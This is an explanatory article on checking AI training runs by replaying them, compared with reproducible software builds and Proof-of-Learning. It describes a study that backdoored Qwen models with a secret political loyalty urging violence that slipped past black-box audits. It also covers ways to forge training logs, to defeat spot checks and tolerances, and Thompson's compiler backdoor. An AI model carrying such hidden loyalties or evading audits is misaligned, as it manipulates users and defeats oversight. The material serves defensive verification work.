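# Re-running AI training to check the original trainers

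## What a training run consists of and how a second team could check it

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them, and nothing in the file shows how training produced them. Someone who wants to know which data went into the model, or whether anyone interfered with it during training, normally has to rely on the account of the trainer, the person, team or company that carried out the training. Re-running the training is a way to test that account. A separate party, the checker, takes the declared inputs (the starting weights, data, data order, code, settings and random seeds that the trainer claims to have used), repeats all or part of the computation, and checks whether it produces the same model.

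Checking a training run by repeating it is difficult in practice. The arithmetic on AI hardware often fails to repeat exactly, repeating a large run costs about as much as the original, and a trainer who wants to cheat may need to change very little of the run.

### One training step

Training repeats one short procedure many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of examples from the training data, which for a language model are stretches of text. It runs the batch through the model with the current weights (the forward pass) and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the text. Then it works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.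 The simplest optimizer multiplies the gradient by a small constant, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the old weight. For example, a weight of 0.500 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.498.

Most large models are trained with a more elaborate optimizer, Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and uses both to set the size of each update. The update therefore depends on the history of the run as well as on the current batch. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, write the step as a function that takes weights, optimizer values and a batch, and returns new weights and new optimizer values. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, argued that the starting weights, the update rule and the order of the data together determine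 the final weights, so re-running training from a false account of the data would not reproduce the model. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's federal office for information security, assumed that repeating the same arithmetic always gives the same result.

### What the trainer has to save

To re-run only part of a training run, a checker needs a saved starting point. Trainers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one point in training, mainly so that a crashed job can resume. Resuming exactly also requires the optimizer values, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. A segment is the consecutive steps between two saved checkpoints. In a replay, the checker runs a segment again from its saved starting state and compares the result with what the trainer recorded.

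The training state is much larger than the model, so a public release of weights leaves out most of what a replay needs. *FastPersist* (2024), which describes a system for writing checkpoints faster, puts the training state at roughly 14 bytes per weight in the usual set-up, with 2 for the weight and 12 for Adam's values. A model with 7 billion weights therefore has a training state of 98 gigabytes, of which the weights take up 14. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), an engineering study of post-training on a Qwen model, the full checkpoint took 923 gigabytes and the version for everyday use took about 225.

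Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Training Reproducible Deep Learning Models*, list the starting weights, the shuffling of the data and the order of the batches among the random choices in a training run. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula, and the number that starts the formula, called the seed, fixes these choices. Declaring the seed is not quite enough, because the generator also depends on the hardware. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU each use a different generator and draw different sequences from the same seed.

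Developers divide training into pretraining, a long first stage that uses a large body of text, and post-training, the later stages that shape the model's behaviour, for instance by training it on example conversations. The training steps have the same form in both. Post-training is usually far shorter and is also a convenient point at which to tamper with the model.

### What a dishonest trainer could do

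The simplest way to cheat is to slip undeclared examples into some of the batches and record the declared ones. A trainer could also alter the updates instead of the data. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) simulated this by flipping the sign of a random share of the gradient's entries before the optimizer used them. They also simulated a trainer who skips part of the training and makes up the record.

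A trainer could also run every recorded step honestly and then edit the weights, or train them a little further, before release. A checker who replays every recorded step correctly would miss this unless they also compared the final recorded weights with the released file. Nguyen and colleagues concede that their protocol has a gap of this kind, since it does not require the recorded segments to form one continuous run that ends at the submitted model. A protocol can easily close this gap by requiring each segment to end with the weights that the next one starts from, and the last segment to end with the released model.

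### Why testing the finished model may not be enough

Re-running training would be hard to justify if a checker could find bad behaviour by testing the finished model. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well that works when a trainer has deliberately hidden something. They took Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an openly available language model, at three sizes (1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights) and trained each to secretly serve a particular politician. If a user voiced extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model was to encourage the user to act, even to the point of political violence. With everyone else it was to behave as an ordinary assistant. In many of the 60,237 training conversations, the condition was missing or the politician was a different one, and the model refused.

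The training worked. In new conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time at every size. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations that did not meet it and at most 1% of those about other politicians.

Lamerton and Roger then ran black-box audits, in which the auditor can send prompts and read replies but cannot look inside the model. They used five prompting techniques, from plain questioning to writing the first words of the model's answer for it, and collected 30 replies for each combination of technique, model and level of auditor knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knew only that the model might have a hidden objective. At the second, the auditor knew to look for a secret loyalty, and at the third, the auditor also knew the condition that triggered it. None of the 1,350 replies from the three models at these levels led to a detection. Once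 the auditor knew who the politician was, the highest detection rate was 17%, from direct questioning of the 7-billion-parameter model, and eight of the fifteen combinations of technique and model still produced no detections. Petri, an automated agent that conducts whole conversations with the model under audit, also detected nothing at the first three levels.

The zeros need careful interpretation, partly because each cell had only thirty replies. The loyalty was also so narrow that it appeared less reliably in Petri's conversations than in the ones made to test it, even when the auditor knew everything, so detection failed partly because the conversations didn't always trigger it. But a careful trainer would aim for behaviour that rarely appears. Nobody examined the models' internals either, where Lamerton and Roger think a search might do better.

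Inspecting the training data revealed more. Lamerton and Roger diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random samples from each mixture for concern. With 12.5% of the data poisoned, five of the seven samples with the top rating were poisoned; with 3.125%, one of three was. These counts are tiny, but one poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation. A dishonest trainer, however, would hand over clean data instead, so reading the data helps only if the checker can establish that these data, and no others, produced the model. Replay is one way to do that. As Berghoff stresses, replay shows that the trainer used the declared inputs but not that those inputs were harmless, which takes a separate review to establish.

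### Why a replay does not give the same numbers

Computers hold a model's weights as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, a little over seven decimal ones. In the neighbourhood of 100,000,000, the numbers that this format can hold lie 8 apart. There is no slot for 100,000,001, and the machine rounds it back to 100,000,000. The grouping of a sum then decides its result:

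(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 = 0

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Most rounding errors are far smaller than this, but they turn up everywhere. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example with eight numbers whose exact sum is zero. Adding them in 10,000 random orders gave 102 different totals.

A gradient is a sum of many contributions, and a GPU computes it quickly by splitting the sum among many cores. Under one common method, the "atomic add", each core adds its share to the running total as soon as it is ready, so the order depends on which core finishes first and can change from one run to the next. According to Thinking Machines, most GPU routines repeat exactly on the same machine with the same inputs, and the forward pass of a language model usually contains no atomic adds. Training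 encounters them in the backward pass. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in FlashAttention, a widely used routine for the part of a language model that relates words to one another. By default, its cores add their gradient contributions in the order they finish. They can use a fixed order instead, but this reduces the routine's speed by up to 37.9%.

Re-running the training on a different machine adds more numerical differences. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that the standard software libraries choose among many versions of matrix multiplication based on the GPU model and the shape of the matrices, and each version splits up the sums differently. NVIDIA's matrix units also round differently from one generation to the next, in ways the company does not document. Even on one GPU, changing how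 many examples it processes together can change the result for each example. A checker with newer or fewer GPUs than the trainer will therefore get slightly different numbers even if nobody has done anything wrong.

These slight differences grow, because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit of the starting weights leads to a vastly different final model. This is a strong reason to replay short segments, so that noise builds up over only a few steps before the checker restarts from the next recorded state. Some noise remains even then, and *OVIG* (2026), another replay scheme, allows for small differences between the results of an honest trainer and an honest checker.

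### Comparing the replay with the record

The strictest comparison requires the results to match bit for bit, so any difference means that something in the trainer's account is wrong. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine and software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives exactly the same bits on different kinds of hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software provides only determinism. For an exact match, either the checker needs the trainer's kind of GPU and software set-up, or both sides need software that forces one fixed order of arithmetic on all hardware.

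A checker can accept a match within a tolerance, the largest difference that still passes as numerical noise. Nguyen and colleagues measure the distance between the replayed and recorded end weights, then divide it by the distance the weights travelled during the replayed segment. An error of 0 is a perfect match. An error of 1 means the two sets of end weights differ by the full distance travelled, as happens when a trainer never computed the segment and filed the same weights twice. To set the tolerance, the checker replays segments of an honest run of their own and allows ten times the largest error seen there. This worked without false alarms for two of the three kinds of small network. For the third, an image classifier whose GPU routines do not repeat exactly, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84, and the upper end would accept a result that is off by most of the distance travelled.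 One fabricated run passed because 35 of the 50 steps in the sampled segment were honest, which gave an error of 0.58 against a tolerance of 0.65.

The loosest standard compares only how the two models behave, not their weights. Chen and colleagues count a model as reproducible if the same training set-up yields the same results under the same evaluation criteria. That may be enough for an engineer hunting a bug or a scientist repeating a published result, but it is weak against a dishonest trainer. For example, the secret-loyalty models' word-by-word predictions on ordinary conversations were almost indistinguishable from those of the untouched originals, so a comparison of behaviour would have passed them unless it happened to include the right politician and the right kind of user.

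### Fixing the record before the check

Replay tests the trainer's record, so the trainer must not be able to change that record undetected once checking begins. A cryptographic hash function makes such changes detectable. It turns a file of any size into a short string, typically 32 bytes, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A trainer who publishes a checkpoint's hash commits to that checkpoint without revealing it, because the hash of an altered checkpoint would not match the published one.

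A long run may have thousands of checkpoints, and a Merkle tree, or hash tree, represents them all with one string. The trainer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the trainer to every record in the tree. To prove later that a checkpoint belongs to the tree, the trainer provides it along with the neighbouring hash at each level. The checker then recomputes the hashes up to the root and checks that the result matches the published one. With 1,024 records, the proof needs ten neighbouring hashes, or 320 bytes. In Berghoff's design, the tree holds the starting weights, the training procedure, hashes of the data, the order in which the run used them, and the checkpoints.

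Hashes can show whether two sets of weights match exactly, but not whether they are close, because weights that differ only in the last digit of one number have unrelated hashes. A checker who allows a tolerance therefore needs the recorded weights themselves, and uses the hash only to prove that they are the weights the trainer committed to.

Once the record is fixed, the checker can do a spot check, replaying a random sample of steps or segments instead of the whole run. A trainer who knows the sample in advance can cheat everywhere else without risk, so the checker must draw it after the trainer has committed to the record, using a source of randomness that the trainer can neither predict nor influence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest the hash of the next block on a public blockchain. Liu and Sharma derive the draw from the committed record of the step itself, mixed with a one-time number,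 and count an abandoned run as a failure so that a trainer cannot keep trying for a lucky draw. Even a small leak is enough to spoil the scheme. For example, if the trainer knows that the checker will draw ten segments in all, and the checker announces them during the run, the trainer can cheat freely after the tenth.

### The odds of a spot check

Suppose the checker replays each step with probability p, independently of the others, and the trainer has altered k steps. A given altered step escapes the sample with probability 1 − p. All k escape with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, that is (1 − p)^k. The chance that the sample hits at least one of them is what remains:

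1 − (1 − p)^k

Liu and Sharma use a rate of p = 1%. At that rate, if a trainer altered 100 steps, the chance of checking at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance is 95% for 300 altered steps and 1% for a single altered step. It doesn't depend on the length of the run, so 100 altered steps are as likely to be checked in a run of a million steps as in a run of a thousand. Even when the second team checks an altered step, it can miss the alteration if its tolerance is too loose.

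Nguyen and colleagues tested the fixed-sample version, checking ten segments per run. By the same reasoning, if a tenth of a run is made up, it should pass at most 35% of the time. In their experiments, between 31% and 49% of such runs passed, and the high figure was mostly due to chance in which segments were drawn. They calculated that catching 95% of such runs would take 29 segments. When only one segment was altered, the chance of detection in their experiments was between 1.5% and 12%.

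A spot check is good at catching a trainer who skipped a large part of the work, but poor at catching one who did nearly all of it honestly. How much that matters depends on how few steps a harmful change needs. Lamerton and Roger cite work by Souly and colleagues in which around 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under chosen conditions, in models of up to 13 billion weights. A single batch in a large run can hold more documents than that. One poisoned batch might still not be enough, and Berghoff expects an attack with very few poisoned samples to be much less effective. But Berghoff also describes how a trainer could avoid this limit by recording a segment as having the usual number of steps when it really had many more, all of them on poisoned data. The trainer could then use more poisoned data while still altering only one segment.

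If only one segment or one step was altered, the formula reduces to p. A checker who wants a 95% chance of including it in the replay has to replay 95% of the run.

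## Reproducible software builds: independent parties compile the same code and compare

Programmers had this problem with ordinary software long before anyone had it with trained models. They write a program as source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that users install. Hardly anyone can read a binary of any size. Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that works with Debian and other free operating systems, explains that anyone may inspect the source of free software for malicious flaws, but almost all users receive binaries that someone else compiled. The project's solution is to have several parties compile the same source independently and compare the results. A typical build takes minutes, so they can repeat the whole build instead of spot-checking it.

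### A compiler that hides a backdoor

In a 1983 lecture, published as *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Unix co-creator Ken Thompson described an attack that a careful reading of the source code would not reveal.

The attack works because programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles and use the old version to compile the new one. Information can then remain in the binary after it has been removed from the source. Thompson's harmless example is "\v", a code for the vertical tab character. To add it to the compiler, a programmer first has to write the character's number, 11, in the source. After compiling and installing that version, the programmer can replace the number with "\v", because the installed compiler can now translate it. The source no longer contains the number 11, but the binary of every later version does.

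Thompson used the same trick to hide a backdoor:

1. Add code to the compiler that detects the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password known to the attacker.
2. Add code that detects the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the new binary. The inserted code has to contain a full copy of itself, which is a well-known programming exercise.
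3. Compile this altered source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original, clean source.

Anyone who compiles the clean source with the installed compiler now gets another corrupted compiler, which then corrupts the login program. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny will protect you."

*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler* (2023) describes how the programmer Russ Cox asked Thompson for the original code and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix. The code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. The compiler's clean source produced a binary of 10,724 bytes when compiled with a clean compiler and 12,918 bytes when compiled with the corrupted one. After one more round, the corrupted compiler reproduced itself from clean source bit for bit, so a checker who rebuilt it with the supplied compiler would have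 found a perfect match. In the 1970s, Thompson had let another group at Bell Labs copy a version of the corrupted compiler. According to Cox, the group noticed something was wrong only because a bug made the compiler grow each time it compiled itself.

### Diverse double-compiling

The reply to Thompson came from Henry Spencer, who sketched it in a short online post in 1998, and David A. Wheeler, who worked it out in detail. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives a formal proof and several demonstrations. The method needs a second compiler for the same language, preferably one with a separate history. In the simplest case, the suspect compiler is supposed to have compiled itself from its own source, and the checker does the following:

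1. Compile the suspect's source with the second compiler. The resulting binary, stage 1, will differ from the suspect, because two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But it is the same program, so it should do the same things when it runs.
2. Compile the suspect's source again, this time with stage 1. The result is stage 2.
3. Compare stage 2 with the suspect, bit for bit.

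Wheeler explains why this works with a small program that prints the sum 2 + 2. Two compilers will produce different binaries of it, but both binaries will print 4. Stage 1 and an untampered suspect are likewise two binaries of the same program, a compiler, so they must produce the same compiled file from the same source. If the suspect contains Thompson's hidden code, stage 2 will lack it and the comparison will fail. To avoid detection, the attacker would need to have corrupted the second compiler to match, but Wheeler points out that the checker can choose that compiler after the attack, or use several.

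Wheeler tried this on version 3.0.4 of GCC, a large and widely used compiler, with a compiler from Intel as the second one. Getting a match took a lot of investigation, although nobody had tampered with anything. GCC stored the name of its build directory, so both builds had to use the same name. GCC's build process also reused a library from an earlier stage, although the documentation described a full rebuild, so the finished compiler mixed the output of two compilers. After Wheeler corrected the process for both builds, the files matched exactly.

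A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but someone still has to read the source for malicious code. A match is also stronger evidence when the tools used to compile the code differ more. Developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building everything else, got identical binaries on three operating systems with three major versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this result but thinks it adds only limited confidence, because the three systems shared a compiler family and many other components.

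### Making a build repeatable

Comparing builds doesn't work if honest builds of the same source differ, and by default they often do. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026) lists the common causes as "timestamps" six times, "build paths" twice, and "all the rest". Many tools write the current time into their output, and builders usually fix this by using the SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting to give them all the same date. For build paths, they either remove the directory name from the output or build in the same directory.

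File order is a subtler problem. A program that packs a folder into an archive may take the files in whatever order the disk lists them, which can vary between machines, so the build has to sort them first. The project's disorderfs tool exposes such faults by deliberately making the file system behave inconsistently. Another tool, diffoscope, unpacks two mismatched files and locates the difference. The cause is often trivial. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which the GNOME Clocks program stopped building reproducibly because its sound files got a new serial number with each build. A developer fixed it by switching to another audio encoder.

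The rebuilder also needs the same versions of the compiler and libraries. Debian records them in a "buildinfo" file for each build, but such a record is useful only while the tools remain available. Nanni and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that F-Droid, a distributor of open-source apps, had previously confirmed were reproducible. According to the summary by Reproducible Builds, 83% still compiled, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the total could still pass the check. Missing dependencies, the outside components that an app needs, caused 76% of the failures to compile.

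### Publishing matching hashes

Once a build is repeatable, outsiders can check it without the original builder's help. For each release of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, several contributors compile the same source on their own machines, using a package manager called Guix to fix the versions of the tools, and publish signed hashes of the results. A user can then compare the hash of a downloaded file with all the published ones. If an attacker broke into one contributor's machine and altered the build, that contributor's hash would differ from the rest.

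Debian runs this kind of check on tens of thousands of packages. Its service reproduce.debian.net watches the official archive and tries to rebuild its binaries from the recorded source and tools. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* on 10 May that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps new packages out of "testing", the collection that becomes the next stable release, if the service cannot reproduce them. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Gevers added in a follow-up that maintainers can ask for exceptions.

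Linuxiac's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* reports that when the rule took effect, the service had reproduced over 98% of builds on every type of processor. A separate stress test by Reproducible Builds, which compiles each package under deliberately varied conditions, has a lower success rate. On ordinary PC processors, 95.4% of packages passed, 3.3% compiled but produced different files, and most of the rest failed to compile. Gevers acknowledges that some people call Debian's own test the easy one, but argues that users need to know whether anyone can reproduce the binaries they actually install. Someone checking a training run could make the same argument for copying the trainer's GPUs and software instead of requiring identical results on any machine.

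Debian's rate reflects more than a decade of work by the project, and software without that work is reproducible much less often. Solarin examined 2,000 public code repositories with build instructions for Docker, which packages programs with everything they need. Reproducible Builds reports that only 56% produced any output, and 2.7% of those gave identical files without changes to the set-up. Dietrich and colleagues studied 12,180 releases of Python packages and found that two automated rebuilding services matched the published files exactly in 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds.

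Dietrich and colleagues also tried a looser comparison, which first removes differences that written rules classify as harmless. When the source was equivalent, this comparison accepted 60.2% of one service's rebuilds and 78.9% of the other's, according to Reproducible Builds. The rules work like a tolerance and carry a similar risk, because an attacker can study them too. Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference is harmless when someone is trying to deceive the checker, and prefers to remove its cause.

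### What a rebuild would have made of XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a data-compression package found on most Linux systems. In March 2024 Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine had become slow and traced the delay to a backdoor in the two latest versions. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers. The malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as test files. Only the source archives that the project released for distributions such as Debian to compile contained the altered build script, which extracted the code and put it into the binary.

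A rebuild would have revealed the problem only if the rebuilder treated the public repository as the source, because the resulting clean binary would have differed from the released one. The released archive contained the altered script, so rebuilding from it would have produced the same backdoored binary and a match. If Jia Tan had also put the altered script in the repository, both rebuilds would have matched, and only someone who read the script or examined the program's behaviour could have found the backdoor.

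Debian developer Lucas Nussbaum has since launched debaudit, which tests whether a Debian source package faithfully represents the source it came from, as longform.social reports. Matching a release to its source can be difficult. When Li and colleagues tried to match 2,984 released Python packages to their public histories, the usual method of following version labels failed for 15% of them, according to Reproducible Builds. Released archives often contain files that the repository lacks for innocent reasons, so an extra script can go unnoticed.

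Replay has the same gap when the declared data already contain poisoned examples, and reading a training set takes far more work than reading a build script.

### Where training differs from compiling

Cost is the obvious difference, since Debian can rebuild its whole archive and try again when something fails.

The deeper problem may be that training has no single correct output. When honest parties compile the same code and get different builds, developers treat the difference as a fault and can usually find a timestamp or file path to remove. When honest parties repeat the same training run, rounding alone can make nearly every weight differ. A tool like diffoscope could list those differences but could not show whether rounding or tampering caused them.

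This also weakens the defence against corrupted tools. Thompson's attack has an equivalent in training. If the trainer's software secretly adds poisoned examples, a checker who uses a copy of that software will reproduce the poisoned model exactly. Wheeler's defence uses an independent compiler, whose peculiarities affect the output of the first stage but not the second, because the second depends only on what the first-stage program does. In training, a GPU from a different maker rounds differently, and those differences remain in the final weights. So a checker who uses independent hardware and software for safety normally can't reproduce the weights exactly.

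### A definition for AI models

In *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, Hatta (2026) tries to apply reproducible builds to AI. Copyleft licences require anyone who distributes a program to also provide its source. Hatta argues that this protects users only because the source determines the binary, and that releasing a model's code or weights gives no such assurance. The paper lists seven requirements for a reproducible build of an AI system. They are intended for future self-improving systems, but most would apply to present models.

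The trainer would have to release, in machine-readable form:

- the exact training data, and the code that prepares it, with fixed versions of all the software it depends on
- all the training settings
- the starting weights, or the seed that generates them
- the optimizer values at every checkpoint
- a description of the software and hardware that others can verify by hash

This goes well beyond the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI, which requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta objects that substantially equivalent data will not give the same weights. The definition was a compromise, because many developers cannot legally redistribute their training data, which contains personal information or other people's copyrighted work. Unusually, the developers of OPEN-1B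 released it for exact auditing.

Hatta also distinguishes three degrees of reproducibility. The strictest requires the rebuilt model to match the declared model bit for bit. The second requires them to match after a "known-equivalent transformation", which would presumably include a change of file format. Where the scale of training makes both infeasible, the trainer must state a "reproducibility budget", meaning a numerical tolerance and the statistical test that decides whether a rebuild falls within it. Hatta sets no figure for the tolerance, so the proposal leaves open how much a dishonest trainer could alter the model and still pass the test.

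Hatta would let trainers either name the exact machines they used or supply software that removes the differences between machines. Few users could retrain a model themselves, so independent organisations would rebuild it and publish hashes, as Debian's rebuilders do. As a minimum, Hatta would accept these organisations only rerunning the finished model. That is a much weaker check, because it can confirm which outputs the released weights produce but not how the trainer made the weights.

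Systems that alter their own training also need a permanent log of every change and a guarantee that each altered version remains reproducible. Hatta calls the guarantee an open research problem. Finally, the whole scheme must be affordable. Hatta concedes that in 2026 few organisations could fully reproduce a trillion-parameter model, and proposes starting with small, specialised models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a run. Unlike a matching rebuild of a Debian package, a matching partial rebuild does not cover the whole product.

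## Proof-of-Learning: re-running the segments where the model changed most

Most later schemes for checking training by partial replay build on *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021), which was designed for disputes over model ownership. A thief can copy a model's weights and claim to have trained it, without the expense of training. The scheme was meant to let the real trainer refute that claim by producing the intermediate weights from the training run, which a thief with only the final weights doesn't have. Jia and colleagues also intended it for owners who spread training over many outside machines and want to check that each one did its share.

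Berghoff's earlier design assumed that repeating the same arithmetic always gives the same result. Jia and colleagues dropped that assumption, and much of their scheme deals with the differences that can arise. The scheme is meant to catch someone trying to avoid the work of training, whereas a trainer who plants a backdoor has usually done the work and altered a small part of it.

### What the trainer logs

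During training, the trainer saves the weights at regular intervals and records which examples went into each batch, a hash of those examples, and the settings. The trainer then encrypts this log so that only the checker can read it, signs it, and publishes it with a timestamp. This prevents a thief from copying the log and claiming to have been first. If the data are private, the trainer can withhold them until the checker asks for particular batches. The hashes stop the trainer from substituting other examples at that point.

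The checker first examines the starting weights. Otherwise, a thief could train the stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly, and claim that the run began from a lucky random start. Random starting weights come from a known distribution, so the checker uses a standard statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, to see whether the declared weights fit it. In experiments on two networks, the smaller one's weights failed the test after an average of seven training steps and the larger one's after a single step. A trainer who started from an existing model must also supply a valid log for that model.

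### Picking the largest updates

The checker then works through the log one epoch (one full pass through the training data) at a time. For each epoch, they measure how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints, rank the segments by that distance and replay the top few. In a blog post about the scheme, *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), Jia and colleagues report that replaying the top one or two segments per epoch was enough to expose the forgeries they had tried.

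Proof-of-Learning replays the largest updates because honest updates tend to be small, while a forger who skips most of the training has to make up the missing change in the weights somewhere. The paper tested this on a false log that joined two genuine pieces of training, a short run from a random start followed by a little extra training on the stolen model. At the join, the weights jumped by about the distance between two unrelated models. No genuine update came close to that size, so replaying the largest update in each epoch exposed the forgery. A random sample of the same number of updates would have had a 1 in 390 chance of including the jump.

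How much work this avoids depends on how often the trainer saves the weights. The runs in these experiments had 200 epochs of 390 steps. If the trainer saves after every step, the checker can replay one step per epoch, which is only 0.26% of the run. But the trainer then has to keep 78,000 copies of the weights. For the smaller network, at about one megabyte per copy, that takes about 84 gigabytes. If the trainer saves once per epoch, as many do anyway, the log needs no extra storage, but each epoch is then a single segment, so replaying one segment per epoch means replaying the whole run.

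### Setting the tolerance

The distance between two sets of weights means little by itself because it depends on the size and type of network. Jia and colleagues divide it by a reference distance, which they get by training two models independently with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batch orders. On this scale, 0 is an exact match and 1 is the distance between two independently trained models. The tolerance must be larger than the biggest error in an honest replay and smaller than 1. In the blog post, they put the tolerance at about a hundredth of the reference distance.

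Proof-of-Learning tested this on two image classifiers: ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, and the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Each dataset has 50,000 training images. Replaying ResNet-20's training one step at a time, restarting from the recorded weights at each step, gave a largest error of 0.001. Re-running the whole training from the same starting weights, with the batches in the same order, gave an error of 0.955, which means the second run ended up almost as far from the first as an unrelated model would have.

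The training software's deterministic mode reduced that error to 0.569, but it slowed training considerably, lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and brought no such improvement for ResNet-50. Replaying short segments worked better than using deterministic mode over the whole run. Even with one checkpoint per epoch, it gave a lower error for ResNet-20.

### The claim that forging costs as much as training

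For the scheme to settle ownership, making a false log must take at least as much work as training the model. Jia and colleagues argued for this in two parts. First, a thief cannot recreate the original log, because the hardware adds a little random noise at each step and the number of paths training could have taken therefore grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Second, a thief who wants a different log that ends at the same weights would have to work backwards. They would have to find earlier weights from which one training step leads to the final weights, then repeat this back to a random start. No formula gives the earlier weights, so the thief has to guess and test. Each test requires computing a gradient, which is most of the computation in a training step, so going backwards should take at least as much computation as going forwards. In practice it took far more and worked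 badly. After 50 backward steps on ResNet-20, the error was 0.048, compared with 0.001 for genuine steps, and the weights at the beginning failed the test for a random start.

They could not prove this and presented it as a conjecture about one family of methods for working backwards. In their abstract, they go further and claim that any forger must do at least as much work as training takes. But a forger only needs a log that the checker will accept, even if real training could not have produced it.

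### Forgeries that cost less

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, refuted the broader claim. They produced logs that passed the check and took less time to make than honest training. This worked for both of the original networks and for a third trained on ten classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, even when the forger used the slowest of four GPU models and the real trainer had used the fastest. In most settings, the forged logs had smaller replay errors than the honest ones, so the forgery would have passed under any tolerance loose enough to pass an honest trainer's log.

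The forger in these experiments could alter the training images, as Jia and colleagues had allowed, and the changes were invisible to the eye. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a checker who had the original dataset could defeat the attack by detecting the alterations. But in an ownership dispute, the checker may never have seen either party's data.

Jia and all six original co-authors, joined by Congyu Fang, replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They accept that the scheme can be forged but dispute how Zhang and colleagues showed it. Zhang and colleagues had used segments of 100 steps. Over that length, honest replay errors on ResNet-50 reached a third of the reference distance in their own measurements, so the tolerance had to be loose. But the checker chooses the segment length, and when Fang and colleagues cut both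 the length and the tolerance by a factor of ten on CIFAR-100, the forgery no longer worked.

They then built forgeries of their own that passed under the original settings and took much less computation. One involved no training and passed even when the checker replayed every segment in the log. Another exploited the checker's practice of replaying only the largest updates. The forger knew that the checker would replay five per epoch and made the five largest genuine, so the checker never looked at the rest. Jia and colleagues had mentioned this weakness in the original paper and suggested also replaying some randomly chosen segments.

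### Which assumptions failed

Fang and colleagues trace the failures to two assumptions. The first is that one fixed tolerance can separate honest noise from cheating throughout a run. The noise changes as training proceeds, so a tolerance that suits one stage is too loose at another. They prove that there is always a minimum tolerance that accepts a chosen share of honest steps and, for a given kind of forger, a maximum that keeps false acceptances below a chosen limit. If the minimum is larger than the maximum, no tolerance can do both. Nobody knows how to calculate the best value in practice, because it depends on the hardware and software.

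The other failed assumption is that if the largest updates are valid, the rest must be too. The size of one update doesn't show whether its neighbours are genuine. This problem is worse when the trainer is the suspect, because the trainer knows the size of every update before publishing the log and so knows which segments the checker will replay. A few poisoned batches at the normal learning rate would probably produce updates of ordinary size, which the checker would never replay.

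Fang and colleagues did not disprove a third assumption. They found no low-compute way to produce a log of genuine training steps that ends at someone else's weights. They took a model with a different random start and tried a training step on each image in the dataset, and none of these steps brought it closer to the target. So the forgeries succeeded by exploiting the checker's shortcuts, and it may still be hard to reach a given set of weights by real training without doing the work. But proving that would require solving open problems in the theory of machine learning.

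Fang and colleagues' main repair ties the tolerance to the size of the update. The checker rejects a segment if the difference between the replayed and recorded updates is at least as large as the smaller of the two. The two updates and their difference form a triangle. In an accepted segment, the difference is the shortest side, so the angle between the updates is less than 60 degrees. The rule therefore limits errors in direction as well as size. It stopped every forgery known at the time, but they could not show that it would stop future ones. They also recommend that trainers commit to all the data in advance, and withdraw the original paper's advice to publish the data, because a hash is enough to prevent substitution.

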